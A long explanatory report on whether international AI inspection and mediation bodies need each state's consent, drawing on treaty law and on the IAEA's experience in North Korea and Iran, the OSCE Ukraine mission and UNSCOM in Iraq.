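# Whether international AI monitoring and mediation bodies need the consent of every party

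## What consent means for an international body

International bodies that inspect, monitor or mediate usually work with the permission of the governments they deal with. Nuclear inspectors enter a country because its government signed a treaty that admits them. A mediator can help two governments settle a dispute because both are willing to talk. But governments have set up some of these bodies against the wishes of the state under examination, and a few of those bodies still got their inspectors in.

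In 2026 the same issue arose for artificial intelligence (AI). In September more than 20 national leaders endorsed a call from Norway and Finland for independent safety testing of new frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". As The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), President Trump had told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". China did not sign the call either, but its ambassador told the Security Council that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework", which a determined objector could hold up. The two countries did agree on a hotline to warn each other of high-risk AI incidents. If a group of states set up an AI inspectorate, or an office for mediating AI disputes, could it still work if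 the United States or China refused to take part?

### Four things a state can agree to

Whether an international body needs every party's consent depends on the kind of consent. A state can agree that the body should exist. It can agree to give the body physical or digital access to sites, records, equipment or people. It can agree to take part by answering questions or sending delegates to a hearing. It can also agree to treat the result as binding. A state can give each kind of consent in advance by treaty, or case by case. Companies can also give or withhold consent, usually by contract.

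Suppose forty states sign a treaty that creates an AI inspectorate. Norland, a country with several very large data centres, campaigns against the plan and never signs, but the inspectorate opens anyway. When its staff ask to visit a data centre near Norland's capital, Norland refuses. Norland's diplomats still attend the inspectorate's hearing and hand over some electricity records, because they do not want the forty states to hear only from Norland's rivals. The inspectors conclude that Norland has trained a model above the treaty's limit. Norland replies that it never accepted a limit, which is legally correct. Norland's refusal to sign did not stop the inspectorate from opening, but its refusal of the visit kept the inspectors out. Because Norland had not accepted the limit, it had no duty to obey the finding, although the forty states could publish it and act on it.

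### Mediating, inspecting and watching

How much harm a refusal does also depends on the body's task. In mediation, a third party helps the two sides reach a settlement, which they remain free to refuse. Conciliation is more formal. A commission hears the parties, examines the dispute and proposes terms, which are not binding either. Article 33 of the United Nations Charter lists both among the peaceful means that states should try, along with arbitration and judicial settlement, whose outcomes are binding.

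The other jobs involve gathering or checking information. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991) defines fact-finding as any activity for getting detailed knowledge of a dispute or situation that UN organs need for their peace and security work. Monitoring is the regular collection of information about what states or companies do. Verification is the narrower job of checking whether a party keeps a rule that it has accepted or that somebody has imposed on it.

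Sources define "verification" differently. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), counts monitoring and reporting as kinds of verification. Krawec, who examined 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, for their possible use on AI, defines verification as confirming that actors comply with agreed-upon rules. The requirement that rules be agreed makes this definition hard to apply to a hold-out state, one that refuses to join a body whose work depends on it or concerns it. Anyone with a satellite can monitor a hold-out, but there is no compliance to verify until some rule applies to it.

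### The legal starting point

The classic statement on consent comes from a dispute over Eastern Carelia, a Russian province next to Finland. Finland and Soviet Russia signed the Treaty of Dorpat in 1920, and Russia attached a declaration that spoke of autonomy for the province. Finland said the declaration was a binding promise that Russia had broken. Russia said that Carelia was its own affair and that the declaration was for information only. Finland went to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, of which Russia was not a member. The League's rules provided for inviting a non-member to accept the duties of membership for a single dispute. Estonia relayed the invitation, and Russia declined. The League's Council then asked the world court of the time for an advisory opinion, a legal view that binds nobody. This was Finland's idea, according to *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle*,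 from the European Society of International Law (ESIL).

The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) declined to give an advisory opinion. It held that international law does not allow anyone to compel a state to submit its disputes to mediation, arbitration or any other peaceful settlement without that state's consent. A state may give this consent "once and for all", as League members had done by joining, or for one case only, but Russia had done neither. The Court's second reason had more to do with evidence than with sovereignty. The question was what Finland and Russia had agreed at Dorpat, and the Court doubted that it could find enough material to answer it because Russia refused to take part.

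These two reasons are separate, and a body might escape the first but still face the second. The first is also disputed. Four of the judges did not accept that an opinion was impossible. The present International Court of Justice has upheld the doctrine since 1950, but *Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice in Respect of Disputes* argues that it should stop, because the principle of consent never required such restraint. ESIL's essay argues more mildly that the Court may refuse to advise on an unwilling state's dispute but has no duty to refuse. If the critics are right, outsiders may give an opinion on a state's dispute without its consent, but they still cannot make the state obey.

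Treaties have a similar limit. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the basic rules for other treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept an obligation expressly in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it assents to a right unless it indicates otherwise. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it is not absolute. One exception is that a treaty rule can bind outside states if states generally recognise it as customary law, but this is unlikely for a technology that changes every few months.

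Article 34 does not stop forty states from founding an inspectorate among themselves or collecting information about a forty-first. Under the Convention, a state's consent can also be valid even if the state gave it under pressure. Article 52 voids a treaty that a state signed under a threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter, but it does not mention sanctions or export controls.

Under the UN General Assembly's declaration, which was adopted without a vote, the UN needs a state's prior consent to send a fact-finding mission to its territory, "subject to the relevant provisions" of the Charter. The rest of the declaration is mostly encouragement. States should "endeavour" to admit missions, and a state that refuses should give its reasons if it thinks that appropriate and keep the refusal under review.

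### Ways round a refusal

An international body can most simply get around a government's refusal by relying on consent the government gave earlier. A government that signs a treaty with an inspection clause has agreed to future visits, and it cannot lawfully turn inspectors away just because it has changed its mind. Compulsory conciliation applies the same principle to disputes, since one party can start the procedure alone if both accepted it in an earlier treaty. Timor-Leste started conciliation with Australia this way.

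However, a state can withdraw consent that it gave in advance. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects states to want a plausible exit from any AI agreement, because their view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. It also warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. An AI inspectorate built on advance consent would therefore probably have to accept that its members can leave.

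Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council much stronger powers. Once the Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. If those fall short, it can turn to force. The UN has no troops of its own, so in practice the Council authorises others to use force, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* explains. Under Article 25 all members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Charter's general ban on intervening in domestic matters does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII. The words "subject to" in the 1991 declaration leave room for this exception. The Council's main use of Chapter VII for weapons inspections was in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had arguably consented by joining the UN, but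 when governments talk about consent they usually mean agreeing to a particular team of inspectors rather than a general promise to obey the Council.

The veto limits the Council's power to compel inspections. A Council decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council deals with it under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, but not under Chapter VII. The United States and China can therefore each block compulsory inspections of themselves and of any state they want to protect. This makes it nearly impossible for the Council to impose inspections on the two countries that matter most for AI, although in principle it could still impose them on others.

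The General Assembly can create subsidiary bodies by a simple majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions, and no state has a veto. On peace and security, though, it can only make recommendations to states. A majority can therefore create a body and give it a mandate, but can't require any state to give it access.

Much monitoring does not need the consent of the state being watched. The 1991 declaration asks the Secretary-General to monitor the state of international peace and security "regularly and systematically", and it attaches no condition of consent. States also observe each other from outside with satellites, seismic sensors and other tools that arms controllers call national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden AI work by whose cooperation each needs. Five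 need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which the state has to allow. The last two, which track or report on chips, need agreements that bring in the main hardware makers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates satellite images as a help in finding hidden AI data centres, especially when inspectors can then visit the suspect site, but the state has to consent to such a visit.

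### What there is to monitor in AI, and who holds it

The four main things to monitor in AI are the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, the data centres that house thousands of these chips, the training runs (long computations that turn data into a working model), and the models themselves, which are essentially very large files of numbers. The processing power involved is called compute. It is measured in chips or in arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP). Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

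Chips attract the most attention because they are physical. Harack and colleagues point out that verifiable controls are easier to place on hardware than on data or algorithms, AI's other main inputs. They also find that a state cannot reliably learn from outside what computations a rival is running, even if it can see the rival's investment in chips and power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, says that banning dangerous development directly would be ideal. Because nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule, it instead proposes checking that chips are not being used for large training runs.

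*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspectors' visits to data centres and chip plants as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot give continuous coverage. Counting chips by hand requires physical access, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that this calls for a tighter and more detailed agreement among the participants.

Inspectors can count chips even when the host is unhelpful, but they probably cannot test a model without the developer's cooperation, because the developer has to hand over the right model. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes, would have verifiers confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly for safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector must be as capable as the inspected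 party to check capabilities, but not to check physical quantities such as nuclear material.

Most of the hardware belongs to companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip ownership, calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data don't cover every chip. The owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable models), own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in December 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

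An inspector who wanted to examine one training run might need consent from the developer, the cloud company that owns the building or the chips, and the government of the country where they are located. Each has reasons to hesitate. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states fear exposing weak points in their industrial and military systems, while companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead. Harack proposes privacy-preserving computing, in which the developer runs agreed code on its secret data and the inspector can trust the result without seeing the data. That would make consent easier to give, but the developer would still have to agree to run the code.

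## Nuclear inspectors: access granted by treaty and later withdrawn

Several proposals for an AI inspectorate use the IAEA as a model. In most countries its inspections go ahead without much trouble. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. North Korea and Iran also agreed by treaty to admit inspectors, and both later shut them out.

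### How the agency gets in

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that nobody used the agency's help for military ends. Joining the agency has never obliged a state to open all its nuclear sites. The general duty to accept inspection comes from Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the agency's system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, have no such duty.

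Before inspectors can enter, each state that joins the treaty must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency, usually based on INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, declares where the material is and gives the agency the design of each facility. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras that would show whether anyone had moved anything between visits. The state can object to particular inspectors.

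The model text provides for special inspections of sites that a state has not declared. If the agency decides it has too little information to do its job, it can ask to see additional places, but it gets this access "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, they can go to arbitration, or the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can decide the matter is urgent and call on the state to act at once. The Board's call obliges the state to comply, but inspectors still can't enter until the government lets them.

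In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares much more, including where it makes centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and inspectors can visit places outside the declared facilities, often at a day's notice. But the protocol is a separate agreement that a state may decline.

If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's Statute requires the Board to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off technical aid, but it cannot force entry.

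### North Korea, 1992 to 2009

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. It submitted its first declaration in May 1992, and inspectors began checking the declaration at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex. They compared the declared plutonium with the waste left over from extracting it. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of reactor fuel should match, but these did not, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

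American intelligence found two buildings in North Korea that seemed to hold nuclear waste, although North Korea had tried to camouflage them. The buildings might have shown how much plutonium the country had produced. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit, North Korea said they were military installations and refused.

The IAEA moved carefully at first. It suggested an informal visit by officials, thinking that North Korea would find this easier to accept than a special inspection, which the agency had never before demanded at an undeclared site. In January 1993 it raised the special-inspection articles and sent a mission to Pyongyang. On 9 February Hans Blix, then director general, formally demanded the inspection. North Korea rejected it, and a history hosted by the United Nations sets out what followed:

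- On 25 February the Board backed Blix's demand.
- On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.
- On 1 April the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.
- On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

The Council's resolution called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In April the IAEA had also offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites but received no answer.

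In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and then treated inspections as a favour. In a paper the IAEA published, North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the NPT and attributed the remaining inspections to its own "voluntary and well-intentioned steps". It let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. By December 1993 the IAEA's director general was telling its Board that such limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about the declared sites.

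In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that stopped inspectors from working out the fuel's history. The agency thus lost its best remaining evidence of whether this was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed. An earlier load could have supplied the missing plutonium. The Board suspended most technical aid in June, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The agency held that the safeguards agreement still applied, but North Korea said it no longer had to let inspectors work under it.

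Under the Agreed Framework, reached with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for new power reactors and fuel oil, and it allowed the agency to monitor the freeze. This gave inspectors more secure access than before, and they stayed at Yongbyon continuously for eight years. They could confirm that five facilities, two of them unfinished, remained frozen, but they could not see activity elsewhere or settle the 1992 question, even after 17 rounds of technical talks. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme.

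The bargain then collapsed. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and on 22 December North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras. Five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave. In January 2003 it announced that it had left the NPT, and the treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether it had. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern". The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

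Inspectors returned in July 2007 under another political deal and confirmed that five facilities had shut down. In September 2008, at North Korea's request, they removed their seals and cameras from the plant that extracts plutonium. In April 2009 North Korea ended all cooperation, and the inspectors left on the 16th. Since then outsiders have had to follow the programme from a distance.

Political bargains therefore kept inspectors at Yongbyon for much longer than the treaty did, but under them inspectors saw only what North Korea had listed. The treaty had required a complete declaration, which inspectors could check for omissions.

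### Iran and the Additional Protocol

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that it has applied the Additional Protocol only intermittently. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal it had made with six powers and the European Union, and stopped again in February 2021.

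On the same day in 2021 Iran also dropped a rule known as modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had accepted the rule in 2003 as part of the arrangements under its safeguards agreement, and the agency maintains that Iran cannot cancel it alone. The protocol's legal position was different because Iran had never ratified it, although the Security Council had called on it to do so. In both cases the agency stopped receiving the information. It also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, so it no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

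Inspectors still knew a great deal about the declared sites. Before the June 2025 strikes, they had verified more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's three enrichment plants, according to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* by Rauf (2025), a former head of the agency's verification and security policy. They carried out hundreds of inspections a year. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons, and had verified all but 8 kg of it. But it could not explain uranium that inspectors had detected at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate on this.

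### Iran after the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. That first break in access was the agency's own decision, but on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rauf reports that requests for inspections would go to Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which would consider them case by case. Iran had in effect replaced its consent under the treaty with separate permission for each visit, although the agency insisted that nobody can suspend the agreement.

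In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force later that month. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement was no longer in effect. Even so, by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into 12 of the 13 facilities that the strikes had missed, at least once each, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a building site with no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

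Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It had also said that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. These points have some merit, since the agency itself calls the situation unprecedented and a government might reasonably worry about who would learn what the inspectors found. But the agreement requires a special report "without delay" if an unusual event may have caused the loss of nuclear material, and Iran had not sent one. Grossi replied that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

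On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped for a second time. Inspectors have since entered only one facility, the Bushehr nuclear power station. They were there from 1 to 3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and again in September.

In mid-November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work and suggested "incremental steps" towards a return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days after that article appeared, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He also suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, as La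 Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The agency can still learn a little from outside. In February, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency could not find out what the vehicles were doing. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign since June 2025 of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities.

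The most serious loss is continuity of knowledge, the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where each batch of material is. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has now gone more than sixteen months without a check. Rauf notes that the whole 60% stock could fit into 16 or so cylinders, each about a metre long. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but nobody has gone in to check. If Iran readmitted inspectors, they would have to sift through rubble, and some doubt about the figures might never go away.

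### A mission that Russia could close

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), by contrast, lost its monitoring mission in Ukraine because one member state vetoed its renewal. The mission began on 21 March 2014, after Ukraine had asked for it and all 57 member states had agreed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE decides to shut down Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2022). Its mandate had to be renewed by consensus, so any member could block it. Russia did so on 31 March 2022, five weeks after starting its full-scale invasion. The OSCE (2022) announced the closure four weeks later, saying that Russia's position had left it with no choice.

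Russia ended the OSCE mission in Ukraine by refusing to agree to its continuation, although Ukraine, the host country, had not withdrawn its consent. Iran cannot end the IAEA's reporting this way, and the agency reports on Iran every quarter whether or not Iran cooperates. Russia's earlier votes for the Ukraine mission had not guaranteed access either. Vindobona's *Russia Hides Its Operations in Ukraine From the OSCE* describes how pro-Russian forces repeatedly kept monitors away from important places while the mandate was still running.

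### Is treaty consent firmer?

A state bound by a safeguards agreement breaks a rule when it turns inspectors away, unlike a state that grants permission one visit at a time, and other governments can hold it accountable. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against but had no veto on the Board. In October they also opposed putting Iran on the Council's agenda, and lost again because the vote was procedural and could not be vetoed.

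But the Board has much freedom to decide what counts as a breach and when to report it. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that "non-compliance" has no agreed definition and appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements. The four governments behind the September resolution (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) argued that the Statute makes reporting mandatory. Yet they also said, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board had put off reporting for more than a year to give Iran time. China and Russia joined Iran in disputing the vote's legality, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

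The report to the Council has not reopened the bombed sites to inspectors, and it probably won't, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", as quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Council was not split this way over North Korea, but it still imposed no sanctions until the country had tested a bomb.

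Reporting a breach can also push a state toward leaving the treaty. North Korea gave notice to leave the NPT about two weeks after the Board endorsed the special inspection. Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave eleven days after the September vote, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Members of parliament were still debating the idea in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A state may lawfully leave if it gives three months' notice and explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A safeguards agreement of this kind lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so Iran could end its duties under both by leaving the treaty.

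Iran also partly blames the Board for the bombing, because Israel attacked the day after the Board's June 2025 finding. The timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack, but it gives governments that fear an attack a reason to be wary of inspectors, and treaty clauses can do little to change that.

The stronger argument for treaty consent is what inspectors learn before relations break down. They caught North Korea's false declaration within months because the agreement required the country to declare everything and let them take samples. They know how much uranium Iran had in June 2025 because they had been measuring it for years. A government with something to hide would be unlikely to have allowed either voluntarily. The treaty obligation also remains in force when the government changes. In September 2026, after the Assad family had lost power in Syria, the IAEA resolved its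 old questions about secret nuclear work under their rule (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

An AI inspectorate with treaty access could build the same kind of record of chips and data centres, and that record would still be somewhat useful after a state shut the inspectors out. Records of models would go out of date faster, because a developer can copy a model to another building without moving any hardware.

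## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspections imposed by the Security Council

Iraq, like North Korea and Iran, had agreed by treaty to nuclear inspections, but ran a secret weapons programme anyway. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council sent in inspectors with far wider rights than any treaty had given them, without negotiating the terms with Iraq.

### Disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire

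Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo within days, and in November it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" to reverse the invasion. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out, and the fighting stopped at the end of February 1991. On 3 April, the Council set the terms for a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which passed by 12 votes to 1 (Cuba), with Ecuador and Yemen abstaining.

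Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, any material it could use in a nuclear weapon, and the factories and laboratories used to develop or make any of these. It had fifteen days to declare what it owned. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear sites with UNSCOM's help. The embargo on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The ceasefire would take effect once Iraq officially accepted the resolution.

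Iraq's foreign minister replied on 6 April in a letter that the UN circulated in Spanish as Al-Anbari's *Cartas idénticas de fecha 6 de abril de 1991* (1991). The minister called the resolution an unprecedented attack on Iraq's sovereignty, complained that the Council asked nothing similar of Israel, and ended by stating that Iraq had no alternative but to accept. The president of the UN Security Council treated this as "irrevocable and unqualified acceptance", noted that Iraq's National Assembly had also accepted, and declared on 11 April that the ceasefire was in effect.

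### Did Iraq consent?

Fry (2008), in *Dionysian Disarmament*, a legal study of the Council's disarmament orders, argues that Iraq's letter of acceptance did not make the arrangement voluntary. A customer who walks out because a bouncer threatened him has left no more freely than if the bouncer had thrown him out, and Iraq knew that the bombing could resume. Fry adds that the Council did not legally need Iraq's acceptance, because its decisions already bound Iraq as a UN member.

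Marauhn (1992), in *The Implementation of Disarmament and Arms Control Obligations Imposed upon Iraq*, also traces Iraq's duties to the Council's order rather than to any agreement. So it matters whether the Council had the power to give that order. Chapter VII does not mention disarming a state after a war, and the International Court of Justice had held in 1986 that no rule limits a state's weapons unless the state has accepted it. Marauhn concludes that the Council had the power because it had linked Iraq's weapons to the attack on Kuwait, but that its measures had to be proportionate. If the Council never pursued its stated goal of a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, Iraq's duties might eventually lapse.

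Iraq's acceptance of Resolution 687 can arguably still be called consent. Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, observes that the resolution set terms usually found in a peace treaty. Defeated states rarely sign such treaties gladly, but other governments still hold them to the terms. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by force only if the force was unlawful, and the Council had authorised the force used against Iraq, so Iraq's acceptance would probably have been valid even if the resolution had been a treaty.

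In practice, UNSCOM's inspectors needed Iraq's acceptance. Security Council Resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring in October 1991, but Iraq called them unlawful. UNSCOM reported in March 1992 that it could "neither legally nor practicably" start the monitoring. Iraq accepted the plans only in November 1993, more than two years after the Council had made them binding.

### UNSCOM's powers

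Unlike the IAEA under ordinary safeguards, UNSCOM chose which sites to inspect, and Iraq had to accept every inspector it sent. In May 1991, Iraq agreed in an exchange of letters to give UNSCOM's staff "unrestricted freedom of entry and exit", in the words of a later White House account. In Resolution 707 that August, the Security Council demanded immediate access to any area, facility, equipment, record or vehicle that the inspectors wanted to see.

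UNSCOM could stop vehicles on the road, take away documents and install cameras that it controlled remotely. It flew its own helicopters and a US-supplied U-2 reconnaissance plane over Iraq. The Council's president confirmed in September 1991 that UNSCOM alone would judge which documents, sites and materials were open to inspection. Iraq also had to pay for the work, although by the end of that year the IAEA had postponed one inspection for lack of money.

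Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM with a small permanent staff and borrowed most of its experts from governments. About 280 people from 34 countries had taken part in its inspections by the end of 1991.

### Obstruction

Iraq tested these rights from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In September a team of 37 inspectors found a large collection of papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons work. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back, and when the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq held the team in the site's car park for four days. It let them leave with the documents after the Council's president threatened enforcement action.

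Threats of force, and sometimes force itself, settled several later disputes. When Iraq banned UNSCOM's aircraft in January 1993, France, the United Kingdom and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq let the flights resume. That summer it refused to allow cameras at two missile test stands, then gave way after the Council warned of "serious consequences".

Iraq could gain a good deal by delaying inspectors, even if it eventually let them in. In July 1992 it kept a team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. UNSCOM had reliable information that the building held weapons archives, and when inspectors got in, they saw signs that somebody had removed things. In March 1996 teams waited up to 17 hours outside sites. In September 1997, according to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, inspectors waiting to enter a site that Iraq called "sensitive"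 filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river.

That autumn Iraq declared that "presidential sites" were closed to inspectors altogether, and it eventually listed eight. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad in February 1998 and signed a memorandum in which Iraq promised unrestricted access and the UN agreed in return to special procedures for the eight sites. UNSCOM had made its first visits to all eight by 4 April, but the delay had given Iraq months to remove anything it wanted to hide.

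### What the inspectors found and destroyed

In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq listed 53 long-range missiles and some chemical weapons, and denied having a biological programme. A year later it admitted to 89 more missiles and said that it had secretly destroyed most of the undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991. Destroying them without international supervision broke the resolution and caused trouble for the next decade, because Iraq could not produce good evidence of what it had destroyed.

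Supervised destruction of the declared weapons went fairly well. UNSCOM sent its first team to destroy chemical weapons in early 1992, and the team disposed of 463 rockets and about 2.5 tons of the nerve agent sarin. By June 1994 UNSCOM had finished destroying large quantities of chemical agents and the equipment for making them. The IAEA arranged for Iraq's highly enriched uranium to leave the country.

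The biological programme was harder to uncover. At first Iraq admitted only to defensive research. On 1 July 1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, it conceded that the programme was offensive but denied having put any agent into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly blamed him for hiding information, admitted making biological weapons, and took inspectors to a mass of documents on a chicken farm. The documents led to further admissions about the nerve agent VX and work on a nuclear bomb. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant, in 1996.

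Iraq first admitted to having an offensive programme five weeks before Kamel left, which undercuts the common view that the inspections had failed until he defected. But UNSCOM had been in Iraq for four years by then, and without the defection it might have taken much longer to learn that the weapons existed.

### The collapse of 1998 and the spying

The Security Council had promised to end the embargo on Iraq's exports if Iraq disarmed, but any permanent member could block the decision to end it. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraq's leaders could reasonably conclude that they would gain nothing by cooperating further.

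In early 1998, panels of experts found Iraq's accounts of its VX, missile warheads and biological weapons incomplete. On 5 August, Iraq suspended cooperation. The Council unanimously condemned this and stopped its regular reviews of the sanctions, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. But on 31 October, Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. From 16 to 19 December, the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq without express authorisation from the Council. UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff just before the bombing, and Iraq never let them back.

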